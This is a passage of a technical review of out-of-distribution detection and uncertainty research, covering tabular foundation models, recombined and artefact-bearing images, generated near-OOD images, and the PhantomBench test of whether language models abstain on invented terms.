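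*Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on loan repayment, lead in children's blood, and voter turnout. AUROC was typically 0.3 to 6 percentage points lower on the shifted data. The largest drop occurred when the models predicted blood lead for children at a different level of household poverty. The study did not measure uncertainty or include intensive care data.

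*Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models led on small tables and on random splits, but tree-based and conventional deep learning models did better when the test rows came from new groups, such as an unseen hospital. *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (2026) used intensive care data from MIMIC-IV. An adapted foundation model ranked patients' risks in the right order 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for standard Cox regression. These results came from ordinary cross-validation, so they don't show how the model would handle a new kind of patient.

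Two studies from November 2026 do measure uncertainty. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 shifts, with each detector set to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary batches. Each batch contained 128 rows, which is much easier to judge than a single patient. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 56% for single patients and is normally distributed with the same spread in familiar and unfamiliar patients. The two means then differ by 0.21 standard deviations, but averaging over 128 patients increases this to 2.4 standard deviations of the average, enough to detect 78% of shifted batches. A hospital might therefore notice that its population has changed even if it cannot tell which patients are unfamiliar.

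Nguyen and colleagues also separated harmful shifts from harmless ones, by whether the model's accuracy fell noticeably. The two medical tables in their study gave these results:

| Share of batches with an alarm | Heart disease (accuracy fell by 15.6 points) | Diabetes readmission (accuracy rose by 2.3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 77% | 39% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% |
| CALD, the study's own method | 71% | 92–100% |

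The Mahalanobis distance detected both changes perfectly, including the harmless one. CALD retrains the final part of the model to disagree with the model's original predictions on the new batch while staying accurate on known examples, which should be harder when the batch resembles those examples. CALD had the best balance of correct and false alarms overall across the 14 shifts, but not on these two tables.

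Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, examined single rows from people and other sources missing from the context. The average confidence of three foundation models fell by about five percentage points on such rows. On a table of hand gestures, one model's median confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.51, lower than its 0.76 for a class it had never seen. On three other tables, including one on dementia, confidence was higher for rows far from the context, so newer models still have the old problem in some cases.

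Unlike the earlier medical studies, Wu and colleagues want a detector to accept a patient from a new group if the patient's true class is known, and to reject only unknown classes. By that standard, a model that predicts death should accept every held-out group, since each patient either dies or survives. Their method instead uses held-out groups for calibration. It removes some groups from the context, scores them as if they were new, and uses those scores as the reference for what is normal in an unfamiliar patient.

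## Images with rearranged parts, familiar backgrounds and added artefacts

Testers can recombine features in a table by moving values between rows. A single pixel means little on its own, so image testers work with larger units: the parts of an object, an object and its background, or an artefact, such as a ruler, that is in the picture but unrelated to its subject. They can also make two versions of the same case that differ in only one of these units, which was not possible in the intensive care studies.

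### Regrouped classes and impossible objects

Liu and colleagues built two tests of recombination. One uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They chose 25 classes by hand and sorted them into ten groups whose members share parts, such as teapot and pitcher, or unicycle, tricycle, tandem and mountain bike. Within a group, each class in turn counts as in-distribution and the others as out-of-distribution.

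For the other test, an image generator drew a "surreal industrial design prototype" of an object with one part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. The in-distribution half used the same prompt and random seed, but with the part in its normal position. Liu and colleagues then checked the pictures and removed those in which the part had changed too much or the object was no longer coherent.

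Most of the detectors they compared use CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give a picture and its matching text similar embeddings. The score *MCM* (maximum concept matching) compares a picture's embedding with that of a caption for each class name, such as "a photo of a cup", turns the similarities into probabilities with softmax and takes the largest. "In-distribution" therefore means that a picture shows one of the listed classes, regardless of what CLIP was trained on.

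The table gives AUROCs for four detectors. The usual OOD datasets contain scenes, wildlife and textures that look clearly different from the ImageNet classes. Liu and colleagues propose CoOD, and CoOD-F is a faster version of it.

| Detector | Usual OOD datasets | Regrouped classes | Generated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.2% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| ViM | 61.9% | 55.6% | 76.3% |
| CoOD-F | 95.4% | 64.6% | 81.1% |
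| CoOD | 96.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% |

MCM did well on the usual datasets but was close to chance on the generated objects. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal objects, MCM also accepted 95.5% of the impossible ones, where a random score would have accepted 95%. Most of the other CLIP-based scores had AUROCs between 50% and 60% on this test.

The result shows only that moving the part made almost no difference to the MCM score, not that the impossible objects scored highly. MCM may have given both the normal and the impossible objects low scores, because the normal ones are also surreal prototypes that look unlike ordinary photographs.

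ViM has the opposite pattern, with 61.9% on the usual datasets and 76.3% on the generated objects. It combines the class scores with a measure of how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions in which the training embeddings vary. A part in the wrong place may increase this measure, but so might a flaw in the drawing. The shared prompt and seed control for features common to all the generated pictures, such as style, but not for flaws that appear only when the generator draws something impossible, such as a smeared joint where the handle meets the inside of the cup. Some of ViM's success may come from these flaws.

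The regrouped classes avoid this problem because the photographs are real, but they test arrangement less strictly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the classes in a group also differ in other ways. Some hardly differ in arrangement. The paper lists the same three parts (bowl, rim and base) for a mixing bowl and a soup bowl, and the parts fit together in the same way. "Cup" and "coffee mug" are separate classes, though many people would use either name for the same object. An AUROC of 68.8% may therefore partly reflect overlapping class names.

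### Scoring the parts and their arrangement

CoOD combines two scores, both of which are higher for familiar inputs. The *component shift score* measures whether the right parts are present. A language model lists the parts of each class, such as rim, body, handle and base for a cup. CoOD locates each part in the picture, blurs everything else, and computes the probability that the visible region matches the part's name. For each class, it multiplies the average of these probabilities by the probability of the class, and the score is the highest result.

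All four parts of a cup are still there when the handle is on the inside, so this score should change little. The *compositional consistency score* is meant to catch the difference. It matches small patches of the picture one to one with similar patches in a training image, then looks for a single transformation M (a shift, rotation, stretch or shear of the whole picture) that carries the patches to the positions of their partners. For n matched pairs, the score is

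$$\mathrm{CCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} e^{-\lVert M(e_i)-e_j\rVert^2}\,\langle z_i, z_j\rangle,$$

where e is a patch's position, z its embedding, and the last factor the similarity of the two embeddings. A pair that lines up perfectly counts in full. If a distance of 1 remains after the transformation, its weight falls to 0.37, and at a distance of 2 it falls to 0.02. Turning a whole cup on its side moves every patch in the same way, so M can undo it. No such transformation can move the handle to the outside and leave the body where it is.

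CoOD reached an AUROC of 94.2% on the generated objects, far above MCM's, but it still accepted 46.4% of the impossible objects at the threshold that accepts 95% of the normal ones. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from checking the arrangement, because CoOD-F reached 81.1% without comparing positions, using one embedding of the whole picture and the names of the parts. Much of the difference between the normal and impossible objects is detectable without matching positions, perhaps because a part in an impossible place is partly hidden or badly drawn. Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of each component of their method on ordinary OOD datasets with 54 classes, but not on the impossible objects.

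A detector that checks arrangement could also mistake an unusual view for an unusual object. Liu and colleagues tested this with ObjectNet, a dataset of familiar objects shown from extreme viewpoints, partly hidden or against cluttered backgrounds. When ObjectNet pictures replaced ordinary photographs as the in-distribution images for 104 classes, CoOD's AUROC against the usual OOD datasets fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, and the share of OOD images it accepted rose from 10.0% to 23.9%. CoOD is also slow, processing about 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for MCM.

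### Real products with parts in the wrong place

Factory inspection provides recombinations of familiar parts that, unlike surreal objects, are realistic as wholes. The standard benchmark, MVTec LOCO, has 3,644 images of products such as breakfast boxes, juice bottles and bags of screws. *UniSLAD* (2026) describes the benchmark's *structural* anomalies as defects such as scratches and dents, and its *logical* anomalies as breaking a rule about the whole, for instance because an object is missing or misplaced. Like ADBench, MVTec LOCO tests anomaly detectors, not a classifier's uncertainty.

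*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) explains that general-purpose detectors, which model what normal patches look like, struggle with logical anomalies, and that the strongest methods model how the image is composed. For example, the detector in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reaches an AUROC of 95.9% on structural anomalies but 89.0% on logical ones. PSAD, which learns to outline the parts from a few labelled images, averages 98.1% on logical anomalies.

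Results differ widely between products, which the averages do not show. GCAD, an earlier method, reaches an AUROC of 100.0% on logical anomalies in the juice bottles but only 56.0% on those in the bags of screws, where PSAD reaches 99.3%. These results support the idea behind CoOD, since explicit knowledge of the parts also helps on real photographs, which cannot contain traces of an image generator. But not every logical anomaly is a recombination, because a missing part leaves the remaining parts in a familiar arrangement.

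### A bird with another bird's head

A tester can also swap a part between two real images. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, did this with IsoPartFormer, a classifier designed to explain its decisions. The classifier divides an object into up to six parts, encodes each one without access to the others, and then adds up a score for every part and every pair of parts.

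The test replaces one part of an image with the same part from an image of another class. It makes the swap inside the model, using the *tokens*, the lists of numbers that represent small patches of the image. The pixels don't change, so there are no seams or mismatched lighting to affect the result. On photographs of 200 bird species, the model kept the original label for the whole image in 81.8% of cases. The score for the replaced part favoured the species it came from in 66.7% of cases and the original species in 0.3%. The model had detected the foreign part, but the other parts usually outweighed it.

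The 81.8% figure measures the prediction, not the confidence. Suppose a model is choosing between two species, and each of six parts contributes equally to the first species' lead. If one part is replaced by one that favours the second species just as strongly, the lead shrinks by a third. A logit lead of 6 falls to 4, and the confidence drops only from 0.998 to 0.982. A lead of 2 falls to 1.33, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.79. The label is unchanged in both cases, but only the second shows much new uncertainty. Using part swapping as an uncertainty test would require recording the class probabilities before and after each swap.

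The 81.8% figure measures how often the model keeps its original label, not its accuracy, because a bird assembled from two species has no correct label. In one of the paper's examples, a Brewer's blackbird receives the wing of a red-winged blackbird, with its red shoulder patch, and the model changes its answer to red-winged blackbird. This is reasonable, since the wing is the most distinctive part. How often the model keeps the label also depends on how strongly one part indicates the class. The share was 91.3% for breeds of cats and dogs, but 48.7% for a dataset of everyday objects, whose classes differ in several parts at once.

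Tomczyk and colleagues also compared IsoPartFormer with a version that uses ordinary attention, so that each part's encoding can draw on the whole image. They made the same 1,040 exchanges in both, always with a part from the species the model ranked second:

| Result of the exchange | Parts encoded separately | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged part still favours the original species | 3.1% | 86.3% |
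| Exchanged part favours the new species | 64.7% | 11.3% |
| Prediction changes to the new species | 17.2% | 5.7% |

With ordinary attention, the rest of the bird strongly influences how the model encodes the foreign part. If this is typical of image transformers, the network could encode a recombined image as more consistent than it is, and the uncertainty score might hardly rise. The experiment doesn't test this, since it reports no uncertainty scores.

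### Backgrounds without their objects

A classifier can also rely on what surrounds an object. In *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Kong and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and showed it photographs from CIFAR-100. Some of these, such as pictures of the sea and of mountains, had familiar backgrounds but none of the objects the network was trained to recognize. It classified the sea pictures as "ship" with an average confidence of about 0.6 and the mountain pictures as "airplane" with about 0.4. The ideal confidence would have been 0.1.

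Their method, KIRBY, produces such images from the training set:

1. Compute a *class activation map*, which shows how strongly each region of the image supports the predicted class.
2. Erase every pixel whose value on the map is at least 0.3.
3. Fill the hole by extending the surrounding pixels inwards.
4. Half of the time, use a patch of the image far from the filled area instead, in case the filling has left visible artefacts.

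Kim and colleagues use these images to train a small *rejection network* rather than to test classifiers. The network receives the classifier's embeddings and learns to separate original images from edited ones. The test images come from six other collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rose from 75.0% with the maximum softmax probability to 93.1% with the better of two rejection networks. This shows that edited backgrounds are useful training examples, but not how uncertain a classifier is about them.

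The paper's comparison suggests that removing the class-defining region is not what matters, despite the method's name. The table gives the AUROC for different training images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger photographs.

| Training images for the rejection network | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random area erased (25–50% of the image) | 95.2% | 83.4% |
| Class-defining region erased | 95.3% | 84.3% |
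| The same, with the hole filled | 96.3% | 87.8% |
| The same, with background patches added | 97.0% | 89.5% |

Choosing the right region added 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on STL-10, while filling the hole added 1.0 and 3.5. Choosing the region may have helped less partly because a random area of that size often covers part of the object. Each step also brought the edited images closer to the originals in the network's embeddings. Kim and colleagues argue that this closeness makes the edited images useful, much as Steinbuss and Böhm argued for outliers in tabular data.

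The same edits could serve as an uncertainty test, since each edited image has an original with the same background, lighting and framing. A classifier that relies on the object should lose confidence when the object is removed. The tester would need a third version, with the object intact and an equally large piece of background filled in, to measure how much of the drop in confidence comes from the filling.

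Tomczyk and colleagues made the opposite edit, keeping the bird and replacing its background with one from another photograph. The resulting combination could easily occur in nature. When the outline of the bird stayed fixed, the prediction changed in 6.5% of 200 correctly classified images with ordinary attention and in none with separately encoded parts. When the software had to find the bird again in the edited image, these figures rose to 18.5% and 21.5%, because the new background usually shifted the area it cropped. Testing the classifier alone would have missed most of this sensitivity.

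### Medical images with and without a ruler

Doctors sometimes photograph a skin lesion next to a ruler or write annotations on an ultrasound image. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained classifiers only on images without such artefacts, then used 250 skin images with rulers and 228 breast ultrasound images with annotations as OOD inputs. These inputs are realistic, but they are not strict recombinations of familiar features because they add an unfamiliar part to a familiar kind of image.

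For each of the 478 images, they also made a copy without the artefact. They outlined the artefact pixel by pixel, covered it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They chose this method over a generative model because a model might have introduced a new artefact or changed the diagnosis.

The copies control for everything about the patient. Without them, a difference between images with and without artefacts could have other causes. In the ultrasound data, 3% of the annotated images show normal tissue, compared with 23% of the images without annotations, so a score could separate the two groups partly by diagnosis even if the annotations had no effect on it.

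Pairs can also reveal effects that an AUROC obscures. Suppose adding a ruler lowers every patient's logit by 0.2, and logits vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing patients with rulers to different patients without them gives an AUROC of only 56%, although confidence falls in every pair.

Anthony and Kamnitsas used the pairs to examine how artefacts affect individual diagnoses. Some artefacts raised the classifier's confidence, and some images were diagnosed correctly only when the artefact was present. They suggest that an artefact can resemble a pattern associated with one diagnosis in training, and also note that ReLU networks tend to be confident on inputs far from their training data. When they discarded low-confidence predictions, a larger share of the remaining artefact images were diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact. This would have looked like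 an improvement if only accuracy had been measured.

The paper's AUROCs compare artefact images with ordinary images of other patients and do not use the pairs. These results are for a ResNet, one of the two network types. "Errors" means separating wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

| Score | Rulers | Errors, skin | Annotations | Errors, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 49.3% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
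| Mutual information, dropout | 49.5% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Ensemble, maximum class probability | 49.9% | 64.2% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

The scores based on class probabilities detected rulers no better than chance. The ultrasound test had only about 55 ordinary images, so chance alone could move an AUROC by around 4 points, and an AUROC of 56% is weak evidence that these scores detected anything. Mutual information, which should respond to a lack of knowledge, was no better than plain confidence. The Mahalanobis distance in an early layer detected the artefacts much better but was almost useless for finding wrong ultrasound diagnoses. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both kinds of score, although this rejects more images.

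*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a larger group, tested 40 detection methods and found that an artefact's colour affects detection. On images of skin lesions, which are reddish, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Black ink still lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points, and purple ink lowered it by 20. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

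Red and black ink might occur on different kinds of images, so the researchers also recoloured the colour charts in the photographs. They turned reddish charts black and gave other charts the average colour of a lesion, keeping the texture. Most methods again did worse on the charts that differed in colour from the lesions.

In an experiment with chest X-rays, researchers changed the training data instead of the artefact. The classifier was trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. When the researchers added small squares covering 1% of the image, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. They then darkened the heart in every training image and trained new classifiers. With these classifiers, the AUROC was 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. The squares were the same in both cases,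 so the difference must come from the features the classifiers had learned to use.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to the directions in which the embeddings vary most. A change of colour tends to move an embedding along these directions, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such movements little weight, which is also why (2, 2) was much closer to the data than (2, −2) by this measure. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several methods. When the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's, methods based on embeddings lost 7.1 points on average and those based on the classifier's output lost 1.5, though many of the latter scored poorly even when the colours matched.

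### Shifted and near-OOD images

The edits so far change either what an image shows or only how it looks. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this distinction to define types of OOD image:

| | Meaning similar to training | Meaning different |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks similar to training** | In-distribution | Near-OOD |
| **Looks different** | Shifted | Far-OOD |

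They then train image generators to produce shifted and near-OOD images from the training set alone. To do so they need a number for each axis. For appearance they use LPIPS, a distance between the activations that two images cause in a standard network, which agrees well with human judgements of similarity. For meaning they use the mutual information of an ensemble, on the reasoning that its members will disagree about an image that belongs to none of the classes. With G for the generator's usual loss, the two training objectives are

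$$L_{\text{near}} = G + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{LPIPS} - \lambda_s\,\mathrm{MI}, \qquad L_{\text{shifted}} = G - \lambda_p\,\mathrm{LPIPS} + \lambda_s\,\mathrm{MI},$$

where the two λs set the weight of each term. The near-OOD generator makes images that look like the training data but divide the ensemble, and the other generator does the reverse. Mukhoti and colleagues then keep only near-OOD images whose mutual information falls within a set range. For ImageNet this is 0.4 to 0.8, and the most that their three networks could produce is 1.10, if the logarithms are natural.

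The near-OOD images contained patches from a training class in an odd order. The generator had no instruction to rearrange parts, but doing so is one way to make an image look familiar without belonging to any class. The table compares AUROCs on these images with those on four existing OOD datasets, for a vision transformer and an older convolutional network.

| Model and score | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Textures | Generated near-OOD |
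|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, softmax confidence | 82.1% | 59.8% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 75.7% |
| Transformer, ensemble entropy | 95.1% | 75.6% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-50, softmax confidence | 52.8% | 51.3% | 58.2% | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50, ensemble entropy | 62.5% | 59.8% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 60.1% |

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that their images are harder than every existing dataset except Species. This holds for the transformers, but with ResNet-50, softmax confidence did slightly better on the generated images than on ImageNet-O. They also observe that models and scores rank in much the same order on all five datasets, and suggest that a tester may not need a separate OOD dataset. The results for MCM and ViM are a reason for caution, because ViM did far worse than MCM on the usual datasets but far better on the rearranged objects.

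Shifted images keep their labels, like the rotated digits of Ovadia and colleagues. For the same transformer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.6 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 26.2 on the shifted ones. The second gap was larger than on any existing shifted dataset in the comparison, partly because of how the images were made. The generator learned to change an image's appearance as much as possible while keeping the ensemble in agreement, and networks that agree about a strongly altered image are often confidently wrong. The shifted images are therefore more like the results of a deliberate search for overconfidence than a sample of what a camera might produce.

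Several of the inputs in this section do not fit the scheme neatly. A small ruler barely changes how a skin image looks and does not change the diagnosis, so by these definitions the image is in-distribution. Anthony and Kamnitsas treat it as OOD and note that some researchers call such images near-OOD, although the images' meaning has not changed. The cup with its handle on the inside also looks much like other cups. Whether it still counts as a cup determines whether it is in-distribution or near-OOD, and whether a classifier should be less sure of it.

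## Invented terms assembled from real ones: PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 23 models on 62,411 invented terms made from real terms and names. Nobody has defined "entermolecule chemistry", for example, so a language model asked what it means should say that it doesn't know the term or that the term doesn't seem to exist. Recombining words largely avoids a difficulty with recombining parts of objects, where the right answer can be a matter of judgement, such as whether a cup with its handle on the inside is still a cup.

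A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so even a newly invented word is split into familiar pieces. A language model's uncertainty is harder to measure than a classifier's because the model produces a new set of probabilities for every token it writes, and these can be spread out merely because there are many ways to phrase the same answer. Testers therefore often check the text itself to see whether the model *abstains*, meaning that it declines to answer, says that it does not know, or says that the thing asked about does not exist.

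### Splitting and recombining names

PhantomBench contains 36,901 *terms* from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 *entities*, which are names of particular things such as events, places and songs. The recipe for terms has three steps:

1. Collect the words in a list of real terms, such as "nuclear chemistry".
2. Make new words by joining the start of one word to the end of another. A program cuts each word at the longest prefix or suffix it recognises, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule".
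3. Replace half the words of a real term with words from the combined pool of real and new ones. Replacing "nuclear" gives "entermolecule chemistry".

The pool also contains real words, so some of the terms recombine whole words, as in "levamisole dermatitis". In others, only fragments of the words are familiar.

An entity's name usually has a part that recurs in other names and a part that identifies it. The program treats frequent sequences of two or three words as patterns, and rarer words or sequences from the same category as fillers. Among historical events, the pattern "Battle for" and the filler "Wagner" combine to form "Battle for Wagner". No pattern appears more than 20 times in the final benchmark.

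Earlier tests often had a language model invent the terms. *HypoTermQA* (2024) prompted a model for 50 nonexistent terms made of several common words, and banned words such as "holistic" that models used too often. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) swapped words between the names of real species and drugs, and also had language models invent businesses, events and products. All 13 models they tested accepted the swapped names more often than the invented ones. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the swapped names and 18.7% of the invented ones. The method of construction may not explain the whole gap, because the subjects also differ, and the swapped names include bacteria, which few people know much about. But Bang and colleagues also noticed that models often recognise their own inventions as fictional, which is a good reason to recombine names by rule.

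### Checking that a phrase is new

Recombination can produce real phrases by accident, so Jung and Gonen searched for each of their 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents containing 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded any that appeared even once. They used the search tool from *Infini-gram* (2024), which counts exact occurrences of a phrase, and tried four capitalization patterns. The search removed 28.3% of the candidates. More than 5,500 of the removed candidates occurred over 1,000 times each, so without the check many correct explanations of well-known concepts would have counted as mistakes.

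If a concept does not appear in Dolma, that is evidence that it does not exist and that it was not in a model's training data. The second inference is strongest for OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma. The full training data for models such as Llama and Gemini are not public, so Dolma is only a substitute for those data.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, made the link to training data more direct by testing Pythia models, which were trained only on The Pile. They took simple facts, such as where a cyclist was born, and replaced the subject with an invented name of a similar kind. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name in a sample occurred 112 to 1,989 times in the main part of the corpus. The median invented name occurred 0 to 2 times, so some of the invented names belonged to real people.

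They then trained a simple classifier to tell real names from invented ones using the model's internal activations. Its AUROC was above 90% for models with more than 2 billion parameters. Yet the models strongly preferred to complete "was born in" with a specific place, even when the alternative was a safe phrase such as "his hometown". A model may therefore fabricate an answer even when its activations indicate that the name is unfamiliar. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, and it may have learned patterns typical of the language model that invented the names.

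### How often models accept an invention

Some of PhantomBench's questions ask whether a concept exists, such as "Is 'entermolecule chemistry' a real term?" Others presume that it exists and ask what it means, or when or where it began or took place. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies each response by whether it abstains. The *hallucination rate* is the share of responses that do not abstain.

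Jung and Gonen ran six core models on the full benchmark:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
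| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

On average, the models accepted an invented concept about twice as often when asked for its meaning as when asked whether it existed. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave a second name for the disaster. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to make up information when the question presumes that the concept exists.

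The meaning questions are weaker evidence for this than the date and place questions, because many of the terms can be interpreted from their parts. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model might reasonably explain "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. The judge is supposed to count this as a hallucination unless the model makes clear that it is guessing. A model can't work out a date or a place this way, yet the average rates for those questions are still higher than for existence. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, accepting 10.0% of the concepts when asked whether they existed but giving a date for only 1.4%. The effect of the presumption therefore depends on the model and the kind of answer required.

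The averages also weight the 17 concept sources equally, so a set of 302 short medical names, such as "Airsicol", counts as much as a set of 28,347 longer medical terms. Weighting every concept equally would raise Llama's rate on meaning questions from 13.8% to 18.8%.

### Newer, larger and specialised models

The other models answered questions about smaller samples, usually of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The newest Gemini model in the study, Gemini 3.6 Flash, accepted 6.3% of the terms and 9.0% of the entities when asked whether they existed, but 41.6% and 30.8% when asked what they meant. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had lower rates in seven of the eight combinations of sample and question. Google has since released Gemini 4. Two versions of it have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, on a test of factual questions in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. That test doesn't use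 invented concepts, so how much Gemini 4 would improve on these results is uncertain.

Larger models were not always better. In the Qwen 3 family, the average rate fell from 21.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 18.3% at 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, the rate rose from 8.2% at 8 billion parameters to 21.7% at 70 billion, but the smaller model was version 3.1 and the larger one version 3.3, and the version may matter more than the size. When Bang and colleagues tested both versions at 70 billion parameters, version 3.1 accepted 40.7% of their swapped names and version 3.3 accepted 66.9%.

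Jung and Gonen also report that *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, hallucinate more than other models. GPT-OSS 20B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 accepted 2% to 15% of the concepts in existence questions but 41% to 67% in meaning questions. However, Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, did worse than both. A fairer test would compare each reasoning model with a version of itself that answers directly.

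It is unclear whether more reasoning helped GPT-OSS. On questions about where a term originated, its rate fell from 72.7% at the low reasoning setting to 43.9% at the medium one, but the medium figure covers only the quarter or so of answers that the model finished before reaching the length limit. Depending on the unfinished answers, the full rate at the medium setting could be anywhere from 11% to 86%.

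Specialised training had mixed effects on how often models hallucinated about terms from their own field. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B. Two specialised versions of Mistral did worse than the general model. The medical version hallucinated on 76.0% of questions about medical terms, compared with 66.8% for the general model, and the legal version on 89.7% of questions about legal terms, compared with 63.8%.

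### Abstaining on the right questions

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that even withholding answers at random lowers the rate "without improving a single decision". They recommend reporting *coverage* (the share of questions the model answers) separately from *risk* (the share of those answers that are wrong).

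To check whether abstention was selective, Jung and Gonen asked the same types of question about common concepts, which occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models abstained far more on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B and the two small Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on common ones than the other models did.

Abstention can be treated as an uncertainty score with only two values. If a model abstains on a share *a* of invented concepts and a share *b* of real ones, and ties count as half, then

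$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

A model that hallucinates more on invented concepts can still be better at telling them from real ones. Suppose one model abstains on 93% of invented concepts and 50% of real ones, and another abstains on 66% and 5%. Their hallucination rates are 7% and 34%, close to the averages for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but their AUROCs are 71.5% and 80.5%.

Other tests give conflicting evidence about whether Llama 3.1 8B is too cautious. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models short questions with answers in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of them and answered 8.7% correctly, while GPT-4o refused 4.1% and answered 52.6% correctly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about real entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on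 less than 3%. Llama's additional abstentions there seem mostly to have replaced wrong answers.

Some of the apparent overcaution on common concepts is reasonable. Many real concepts have no particular date or place of origin, so a model may decline to give one without doubting that the concept exists. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions by type and found more of this kind for common concepts than for invented ones.

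### Invented concepts as a proxy for rare ones

Rare real concepts matter more in practice than invented ones, but they are harder to test because someone has to check whether each answer is true. Jung and Gonen asked whether invented concepts could stand in for rare ones. They compared abstention rates for invented concepts, rare concepts with at most 15 occurrences in Dolma, and common concepts, using eight models, four types of question and separate samples of terms and entities. Across these 64 combinations, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those on rare concepts and at 0.306 with those on common ones. Squaring these correlations shows that abstention on invented concepts accounts for about 60% of the variation in abstention on rare concepts and 9% of the variation on common ones.

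The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen divided abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a similar term or asking for context. They compared the share of each type between groups of concepts using the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The median distance between invented and rare concepts was 0.09, compared with 0.43 between invented and common concepts and 0.42 between rare and common ones. People often disagreed about the types, but the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

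Abstention rates on invented and rare concepts can be highly correlated without being equal. If three models abstained on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented concepts and on 60%, 40% and 20% of rare ones, the correlation would be perfect despite the gap of 30 percentage points. The rates also don't show how many answers about rare concepts were right. An answer that treats an invented concept as real is always wrong, but an answer about a rare concept may be correct. PhantomBench can therefore help predict which models will attempt to answer questions about obscure subjects, but not how accurate their answers will be.

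### Plausibility, hidden matches and substituted terms

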